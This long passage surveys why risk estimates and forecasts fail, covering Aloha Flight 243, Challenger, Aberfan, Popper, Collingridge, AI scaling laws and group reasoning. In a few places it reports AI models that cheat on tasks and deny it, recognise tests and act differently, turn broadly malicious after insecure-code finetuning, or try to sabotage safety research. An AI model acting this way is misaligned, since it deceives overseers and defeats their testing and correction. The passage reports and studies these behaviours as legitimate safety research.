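The chance of disaster is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the study is wrong. A smaller figure in the study would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who put the chance of a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument were as likely to be wrong as the study, the total would still be about one in a million.

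Assuming a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also examine a safety argument for an earlier American accelerator. The argument, which had about 30 steps, put the chance of one type of disaster at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

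That argument had a flaw that nobody noticed until the accelerator had been running for five years. It treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so a flawed safety argument does not always mean that the system is dangerous. But sometimes it does. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

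The least certain number in the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use for the collider. If it were one in a million in the example, the total chance of disaster would be only about 2 in a billion. The formula therefore does not show that an activity is dangerous, only that a tiny risk estimate is not enough by itself. Whoever makes the estimate also needs some reason to expect safety if their main argument fails.

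Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a risk estimate close to zero is more likely to raise it than lower it, because it has almost no room to fall. They recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments, as physicists did for the Large Hadron Collider. The physicists argued that any black holes it produced should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones without harm. If that was also wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Together, these arguments are much more convincing than one alone. But experts with the same training can make the same mistake, so one cannot simply multiply the arguments' chances of error.

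### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On April 28, 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept through the hole and died, and 65 other people were injured. The pilots still had control and landed on Maui.

Boeing had designed the aircraft to prevent this. Strips of metal called tear straps divided the skin into small panels. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, opening a flap that would let the air out gradually. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers also believed that no crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) points out that they based this belief on extensive laboratory work and decades of experience with aluminum aircraft.

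The belief that the tear straps would contain a crack was wrong for one pattern of damage. Where the glue between overlapping sheets of aluminum had failed, salt water got in and corroded the metal, and the rivets carried more of the strain. Tiny, almost invisible cracks formed around many neighboring rivets. Because the cracks lay in a row, they could suddenly join into one longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not contain.

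Downer calls this an epistemic accident, an accident caused by a justified engineering belief that turns out to be false. It differs from Perrow's normal accidents, in which small failures combine in an unexpected way. Here a single structure failed from metal fatigue, a familiar cause. Under most theories of accidents, it would therefore count as preventable, but Downer argues that even perfect tests could not have guaranteed prevention. Engineers always have to judge whether a test resembles real use in the ways that matter, and they make that judgment with the same theories they are trying to test.

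But the industry had long known that some early 737s developed cracks because Boeing had used an adhesive tape that bonded badly if it was too cold or too warm when workers applied it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, also criticized Aloha's maintenance program, though the airline replied that it had followed all the government's requirements. So the accident may not be an example of something engineers could not have known.

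People who knew that the glue could fail did not necessarily know that small cracks would join so quickly, and they could still reasonably expect inspectors to find a crack in time. But the known glue problem was also a reason to question their assumption about crack growth, and more careful inspections might have saved the aircraft even if nobody had questioned it. Downer's subtitle, *Why Some Accidents Are Unavoidable*, is therefore too strong for this case. His concept requires only that competent engineers had good evidence for an important belief that was false, and the crack-growth assumption fits that description well.

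### Why jetliners are reliable all the same

Passengers have good reason to trust airliners even though no test could have shown beforehand that their critical systems were reliable enough. One reason is that airlines fly many similar aircraft for decades, which provides far more evidence than any test. But even if a system never failed in a fleet's 100 million flying hours, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate was below 3 failures per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the rate usually allowed.

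Airlines and manufacturers learn from failures. According to Downer, an epistemic accident, one caused by a false belief in engineering, is likely to happen again because other aircraft depend on the same belief, but it also teaches engineers something new. The Aloha accident revealed a weakness in how engineers thought about metal fatigue, which mattered for other aluminum aircraft. A single near-disaster showed that volcanic ash could stop every engine on an aircraft.

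These lessons remain useful because new airliners resemble old ones. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, where engineers rely more on beliefs that long use has not yet tested. Littlewood and Strigini describe how a manufacturer can start with a system of ordinary reliability, replace a weak part, run the new version long enough to build a record, and then make another small change. Repeating this carefully can achieve a level of reliability that nobody could have demonstrated at the start.

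Judging a new system by the record of similar ones does not always work, even when the changes are small. Strengthening one part of a structure can move the strain to another part that was not built for it. In some large software systems, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Engineers also have no good measure of how similar two programs are, so they cannot easily tell how much of one program's record applies to the next. Suppose a company's methods have produced ten successful systems. Even if all the projects are comparable, an observer with no other information should give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula of (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is far short of what a safety-critical system needs.

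Learning from accidents also requires that people survive to investigate them. An air crash may kill hundreds of people, but investigators can examine the wreckage before other aircraft fail. People cannot make a design reliable in this way if its first serious failure would be irreversible.

### Testing AI models

If an AI model behaves acceptably in 10,000 randomly chosen tests, its developer can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. In a service that handles a million tasks a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures daily. This is acceptable if the failures are poor translations, but not if one of them could cause a catastrophe.

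Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a model that people use for almost anything. Developers also replace their models much more often than manufacturers replace airliners, so each model has less time to build a record, and nobody knows how far its predecessor's record applies to it.

Asking a model what it would do is not a reliable substitute for testing it. The models that METR caught cheating in 2025 disavowed such strategies when asked.

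Test results are also harder to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. Before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought it was being tested but didn't say so. Unlike an aircraft part, a model might recognize a test and behave differently, and then even a very large number of good results would be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

A model's safety case can also be mistaken, a possibility that Ord and colleagues include in their formula. Suppose a developer argues that a model is too limited to cause a catastrophe. If the tests behind that argument underestimated the model's abilities, people would have to rely on its training and safeguards, and the developer would need separate evidence that these work.

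That a particular model lacks the ability to do much harm can be a good argument for its safety. The argument weakens with each more capable model, so developers have to judge how capable the next one will be before relying on the argument again.

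## Predicting the capabilities and uses of a new technology

A developer who argues that an AI model is too limited to cause a catastrophe has to know what the model can do. Knowing the purpose its designers chose is not enough, because users keep finding other uses for an artifact, sometimes with the help of later inventions.

### Function and capability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* distinguishes an artifact's proper function, which its designer intended, from an accidental function, which a user gives it. A screwdriver's proper function is to turn screws, but people also open paint cans with it. An accidental use can become so common that everyone forgets the original one.

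Both kinds of function are uses that somebody has thought of. An artifact's capabilities are everything it could do in some circumstances, whether or not anyone has tried. A designer can state the intended function in a sentence but cannot finish a list of capabilities, because they depend on things outside the artifact. If people can combine the artifact with any selection of 20 other tools, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations, and each new tool doubles the number. Nearly all of them are useless, but the designer cannot check the ones that include a tool nobody has invented yet.

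A new method can have the same effect as a new tool. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues gave arithmetic word problems to a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. It solved 17.7 percent of them, and 78.7 percent when they added the sentence "Let's think step by step." The model was the same, so anyone who had tested its arithmetic before people knew this method would have badly underestimated it.

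### Edison's list

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877 and predicted its uses the next year in *The Phonograph and its Future*, an article for the *North American Review*. History of Information's *Edison Describes Future Uses for his Phonograph* reproduces his numbered list. It starts with taking dictation without a stenographer, then lists books for blind people and the teaching of elocution. Music is fourth, followed by a "Family Record" of relatives' sayings.

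In an 1878 announcement, quoted in a letter in American Heritage (1986), Edison called dictation the phonograph's main use and explained that he was designing the machine accordingly. The phonograph and a rival machine, the graphophone, went on sale as mechanical replacements for stenographers, according to Recording History's *Building the American Dictating Machine Industry*. In *The Perfected Phonograph*, Edison declared in 1888 that his predictions had come true. But by 1892 the trade monthly *The Phonogram* was carrying an advertisement for a numbered list of musical records alongside articles on dictation, and music eventually became the main business.

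Edison did think of music, though people often tell this story as if he hadn't. His mistake was about which use would matter most. Other uses he could not have foreseen. In the 1970s, disc jockeys in the Bronx used the record player as a musical instrument, switching between two copies of the same record on two turntables to prolong the drum passages. They needed amplifiers, loudspeakers and funk records, none of which existed in 1878.

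Edison knew his list was incomplete. He wrote in the *North American Review* article that nobody could yet define the limits of the phonograph's use, because the next day "a trifle may extend it almost indefinitely."

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper tried to prove that some predictions of this kind are impossible. His target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its course. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued as follows:

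1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theory of historical development that supports historical predictions in the way that physics supports predictions about planets.
5. Historicism's main aim is therefore mistaken.

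The first premise is hard to deny, so the argument depends on the second. Popper defended it by arguing that if knowledge grows, we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who had predicted the full theory of relativity in 1890 would already have discovered it. Turing's surprises had a different cause, which was his failure to work out what followed from things he already knew.

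However, a forecaster can predict that a discovery will happen, or how large its effects will be, without knowing its content. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He revised the rate in 1975, but the growth continued for far longer than he had predicted, using manufacturing techniques he could not have described. Popper allowed for predictions like this. He accepted that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions, but warned that a trend is not a law and can end when the conditions behind it change.

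His second premise is therefore too broad if it covers every fact about future knowledge, but it is convincing about the content of discoveries. Being unable to predict that content still seriously limits designers. An engineer in 1975 who trusted Moore's trend could expect far faster chips, but could not have inferred from the trend that people would use them to train neural networks, let alone what those networks would do.

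### Collingridge's dilemma

When designers cannot foresee a technology's effects, waiting for them to appear makes the technology harder to change, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and people have arranged their lives around it. The textbook chapter *Technology in Society* points out that many American towns have streets and buildings laid out for cars. Planners could have laid them out differently a century ago, but nobody knew then what life with cars would be like.

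The same chapter describes a second version of the dilemma, from the philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek, in which a technology can change the values by which people judge it. For example, most concert venues banned photography before phones had cameras, and cameras on phones and doorbells have since changed people's expectations of privacy. Someone who waits to see a technology's effects may judge them by standards the technology helped to create.

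The pattern Collingridge described is common but has exceptions. Chlorofluorocarbons had been used in refrigerators and spray cans for decades when countries agreed in 1987 to cut production because the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. The phase-out worked, partly because chemical companies could make substitutes. The difficulty of a late change depends on what people would have to give up. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that remain easy to correct.

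The dilemma applies to some AI models more than others. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours. But if it has published the model's weights (the numbers the model uses to compute its output), nobody can recall the copies other people have downloaded. Even a model its developer can withdraw may become hard to give up once hospitals and banks rely on it.

### Scaling laws and emergent abilities

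AI has a trend much like Moore's. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, C:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing therefore reduces the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. OpenAI later used a similar formula to predict the final loss of its model GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. Its 2023 technical report shows that the prediction was accurate. But on one test of judgment, larger models had been doing worse, and GPT-4 unexpectedly did better.

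That year, researchers were arguing about how common such surprises were. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues had listed dozens of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p. If errors are independent, the chance of a completely correct answer is:

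P(all ten digits correct) = p¹⁰

Suppose an AI system has to produce a ten-digit answer and has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. As that chance rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent. Progress can therefore look like a sudden leap when only perfect answers get credit, even if the share of correct digits is improving steadily.

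The reply shows that scores can jump without a sudden change inside the model. The all-or-nothing score is still often the one that matters for safety, because a ten-step attack on a computer network may achieve nothing until all ten steps work. Designers could foresee a jump in that score by measuring each step separately, but only if they had already thought of the attack.

### A break in the trend

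In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since 2022, measured on the company's own code. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matches these figures to abilities. Fluent conversation came at a loss of about 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning came at about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but writes that he does not know what they will be. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted where on this scale each ability would fall.

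Loss then proved less predictable than it had seemed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The acceleration may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then gained the delayed computing power and the results of two years of research at the same time. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to AI doing the research. On this view, the scaling law may still describe the effect of computing power, but it could not be used to predict when a company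 would solve its engineering problems or find better methods.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and does not affect the loss measured in pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table gives figures from his comparison, which appear in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The index combines scores from many tests.

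| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering.

In the same post, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. He is trying to act on the early side of Collingridge's dilemma, while companies can still decide not to train a model. Developers would not need to know which abilities lie beyond the limit, but they would need a measure that tracks danger reasonably well. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

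### Forecasts that were too low and too high

Experts have often been wrong about AI, sometimes expecting too much and sometimes too little. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who developed the theory of bounded rationality, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost forty. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have a million cars capable of working as driverless taxis the following year, but in 2020 it had none.

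Forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too low than too high. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would perform the following June. The median forecast for MATH, a set of high school competition problems, was 12.7 percent, but the best model scored 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, the forecasters expected 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5 percent. They were too optimistic about another test, which measured how well image classifiers handle pictures altered to fool them.

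FrontierMath is a more recent example. When the research group Epoch AI released this test of very hard mathematics in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2 percent of it, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected its hardest problems to resist AI for several years at least. Epoch added an even harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best score was about 5 percent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of that set, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

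Extrapolating a trend does not avoid such errors. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, defined as the time a person takes to do them. It first estimated that this length doubled every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a later forum post, reports that newer models imply a doubling about every 3.5 months. Over 18 months, the first rate multiplies the length by about 6 and the second by about 35. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Those models depended on a new training method, the kind of discovery that Popper thought nobody could predict from a trend.

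The measurements are also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit was hard to establish because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that today's tests will be too easy for future models, and nobody can forecast those models' scores on tests that do not exist yet.

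*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems speeding up AI research until they far surpass people. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. He judges this to be several months ahead of the scenario. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's range was wide, though, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and its low end matches Greenblatt's highest figure.

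In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches the opposite conclusion about the same scenario. He compared it with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI, and found that the tasks models can complete in real work are much shorter than the scenario implies. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time at OpenAI also grew far more slowly than forecast. These data cover only four months, and he had little comparable data from Anthropic. Still, the two findings are compatible. Test tasks are well defined and easy to grade, while real work is messier, so a forecast can underestimate progress on tests and still overestimate it in real work.

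### Emergent misalignment

All these forecasters knew which ability they were trying to predict, but *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, reported a change in behavior that hardly anyone had thought to ask about. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also became malicious on subjects unrelated to programming. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and praised Nazis. On a selected set of questions, about 20 percent of its answers were malicious, while the original model gave no such answers.

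The team found this by accident, as Mowshowitz recounts in *On Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained the insecure models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behavior. When asked how well they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the researchers checked whether the scores were accurate.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two further experiments that narrowed down the cause. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers, suggests as a partial explanation that, given everything the model has read, a generally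 malicious assistant is a more probable character than one who is malicious only about code. He also reports that weaker models showed much less of the effect with this training data, possibly because they did not understand what was wrong with the code. A developer who had tried the training on a weaker model first could easily have concluded that it was safe.

Before publishing, the team tested whether other researchers could have predicted the result. They gave researchers who had not heard of it a long list of possible findings, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans calls it a little survey, so it is too small to measure precisely how rare a correct prediction would have been. Judging a result that someone else has described is also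 easier than predicting it. Some people said after publication that the result was obvious, but the survey is a good reason to doubt that most of them would have said so beforehand.

The effect has also appeared outside artificial experiments. Evans describes later work at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during fairly realistic training, then misbehaved in unrelated ways and even tried to sabotage safety research.

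Researchers can try to predict when a known effect will recur. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a set of more than 5,000 questions about whether particular training data would make a particular model worse in one of 16 ways, such as deception or flattery. They scored each forecaster by how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the problem appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the best leading AI model scored 65 percent when asked directly. A forecasting system built for the task scored 80 percent on models stronger than any it had learned from. It combined an AI's assessment of the training data with how often each problem had appeared in earlier experiments and how the model behaved before the new training. The researchers measured behavior with multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model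 does in open conversation. A person also had to name each kind of misbehavior before the system could estimate its probability.

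## Having the knowledge and failing to use it

Some accidents happen even though somebody knows enough to prevent them. Engineers had seen Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal in a test more than two years before the landing, so they could have guarded against it without more research.

Knowledge goes unused for different reasons. A person can know something and not think of it when it matters. The members of a group can have all the necessary facts between them and never put them together. An organization can receive a warning and ignore it. A reminder may be enough for a person who forgot, but it does little for a manager who has read the warning and decided it isn't serious.

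### The general and the tumor

Psychologists use the term inert knowledge for something a person knows but fails to bring to mind when it would help. Turing's forgotten assumption about voltages was a mild case.

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) studied this with a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumor that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Only 8 percent of students who tried the puzzle without help found it.

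Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force but not under a small group, so the general divides the army and sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. When the researchers told students that this story might help with the tumor, 76 percent found the solution.

In a later experiment, 27 students memorized three stories, including the general's, for what they thought was a memory test. After a short break they received the tumor puzzle. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, without saying which, and 11 of those 12 solved the puzzle. Of the 15 who were not told this, 3 solved it, 2 of them only partially and without having thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered about the same amount of the general's story, on average 32 to 34 of its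 43 statements. So most of the students who weren't told about a hint had the answer in memory but did not think to use it.

Dropping the other two stories helped somewhat: 43 percent of students found the solution before any hint, and 76 percent had found it by the end. Some of these students had spent ten minutes on the tumor puzzle before they read the story, which should have made them alert to anything useful. They did no better than students who read the story first.

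Pedone et al. (2001) report that in this line of research, typically about 10 percent of people solve the problem with no story and 30 percent with the story, and roughly another 50 percent solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt's Purdue University thesis, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and also found that the hint made a significant difference.

Gick and Holyoak warned against generalizing from one puzzle and a few stories. The students also had some reason to keep the two tasks apart, since the memory test looked like a separate experiment, whereas an engineer who studies past accidents expects them to be relevant. But the engineer may have to pick the relevant failure from thousands learned about over many years, rather than from three stories heard in an hour. The hint also came from researchers who knew which problem the story would solve,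 and a designer facing a new danger usually has nobody like that to ask.

### Facts that only one member knows

Groups could make up for this, because one member may remember what another has forgotten. But this only works if members tell one another what they know, and Stasser and Titus found in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985) that they often don't.

Students in groups of four chose the best of three candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 items. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four good and four bad, and the remaining items were neutral. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member read only 10 items about each candidate. All four members saw all of A's bad points, but each saw only two of the eight good ones, with no overlap between members. Together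 they still had every item, and the researchers had warned them that others might have information they lacked.

| | Everyone read everything | Each member read a part |
|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred A before the discussion | 67% | 21 to 25% |
| Members who preferred A after the discussion | 85% | 17 to 20% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% of 18 | 18% of 38 |

In the right-hand column, support for A fell slightly after discussion, although it should have risen sharply, since every member could tell the others about two good points they had not seen. Members of these groups remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, although most members had known those points from the start. In nearly half of the groups, Stasser and Titus had arranged the facts so that members would disagree about B and C, hoping for a fuller exchange, but this did not help. All seven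 groups that chose A had at least two members who had favored A from the beginning.

Part of the explanation is simple probability. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, independently of the others. If n people know the fact, then:

P(somebody mentions it) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of a group's four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76 percent chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30 percent chance. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which makes the problem worse when the facts everyone knows favor the wrong option.

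Later researchers have run many such experiments, called hidden profile tasks. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* (2026) summarizes, found that groups discussed much more shared information than unique information, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer when each member had only part of the information. Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, concluded that the main obstacle in the discussion is too little exchange of any kind rather than a preference for shared facts. They also found that some groups chose wrongly even when the discussion itself was not at fault, so members may hear a new fact and still not change their opinions.

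AI agents have the same difficulty. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden profile tasks for them. In one, four agents choose a place of safety during a flood. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The bridge looks usable to an agent that knows only one of these facts. On three of the tasks, people chose correctly 12.5 percent of the time before discussion, 38.5 percent after it, and 60.4 percent when they had all the information from the start. Across all 65 tasks, groups of AI agents chose correctly an average of 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the information.

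Li and colleagues chose their tasks in a slightly odd way, using GPT-4.1, which was also one of the models they tested. They kept only computer-generated tasks that it could usually solve with full information and rarely without it. This guarantees a gap between the two conditions before the discussion but not after it. The 15 models tested, which also included Gemini 2.5, are well behind those of late 2026. Still, neither a model's size nor its skill when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did, so better individual reasoning may not be enough. A simple set of rules for exchanging information helped considerably.

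### Failures of foresight

In these experiments, nobody had a reason to ignore a fact once it came up. People in organizations can have such reasons, because acting on a warning can cost money, delay a project or contradict something already approved.

The sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into British disasters of the 1960s and 1970s. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he described a long incubation period before such events, in which warning signs accumulate but people miss or misread them. He called this a failure of foresight. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his view that people overlook early signs because of shared beliefs about what is dangerous and how to avoid it.

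One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in October 1966, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Three years earlier, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. The coal industry had always looked for its hazards underground and had no policy for the heaps on the surface, so officials did not count the heap as a hazard when they received the warning.

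### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. She studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The designers assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, found almost at once that it did, and over four years they changed what they counted as acceptable.

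| When | What engineers found | How they classified it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring on the second flight | A fault, but tests showed that a ring could lose more material and still seal |
| Early 1984 | Erosion had returned | An expected effect, acceptable within calculated limits |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings on the coldest launch so far | Acceptable, partly because a second ring stood behind the first |
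| Mid-1985 | A primary ring had failed to seal, and gas had damaged the ring behind it | A formal bar to launching, which managers then waived before each flight |

Each decision had some engineering analysis to support it. Once people had accepted a certain amount of damage, they judged the next flight against that amount instead of the original rule that there should be none. Vaughan argued that the managers were not gambling with lives to keep to a schedule. Barkett and colleagues stress in their account of her work that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe.

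### The night before the launch

On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA because the forecast for the next morning was below freezing. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to fill a gap. The coldest earlier launch, with joints at about 53°F, had produced the worst soot, and the engineers recommended against launching below that temperature.

NASA's managers were unconvinced, because soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F and Thiokol had never before asked for a temperature limit of this kind. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then withdrew its objection.

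Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, as one of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified. Barkett and colleagues trace this reversal to years of pressure to keep up the launch schedule. The evidence presented in the meeting was too thin to prove either claim, so whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose.

Stronger evidence was available. The engineers and managers compared the flights on which rings had been damaged, and these had occurred at both low and high temperatures. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at every flight. All four launches with joints at 63°F or below had shown damage, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about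 1 in 300:

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

The warning against launching *Challenger* was ignored, but it was also less convincing than it could have been, because the people in the meeting did not put the existing records together in the one way that would have made the danger obvious. Boisjoly had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed joint could cost lives, so the general danger was known. But it was harder that evening than it is now to defend the specific claim that a launch at this temperature was much more dangerous than other launches.

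### Known or unforeseeable?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use *Challenger* in a broader argument about famous disasters. They argue that before disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and Three Mile Island, people knew about the risks but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They consider it a misconception that these disasters were freak results of unforeseeable interactions.

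Their account of Silicon Valley Bank is a clear example. The bank's risk department ran a test showing that its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, then changed central assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

Three Mile Island also supports them better than one might expect, given that Perrow built his theory of unforeseen interactions on it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A rising water level misled the operators into cutting back the cooling water, as it later did at Three Mile Island. They discovered the problem in time, and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer then warned in an internal memo that the same event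 at full power might well damage the core. More than a year later, such an event damaged the core at Three Mile Island, where the operators had never received the warning.

Kroll and colleagues do not hold this position consistently. Elsewhere they cite Perrow and write that if designers had foreseen a dangerous behavior, they would probably have redesigned the system to prevent it. They explain some of their other cases, such as Chernobyl, partly by interactions among components that were working as designed. People fail to foresee some dangers and fail to act on others they know about. Sometimes one accident involves both failures, because people in one office can be surprised by what people in another have already described.

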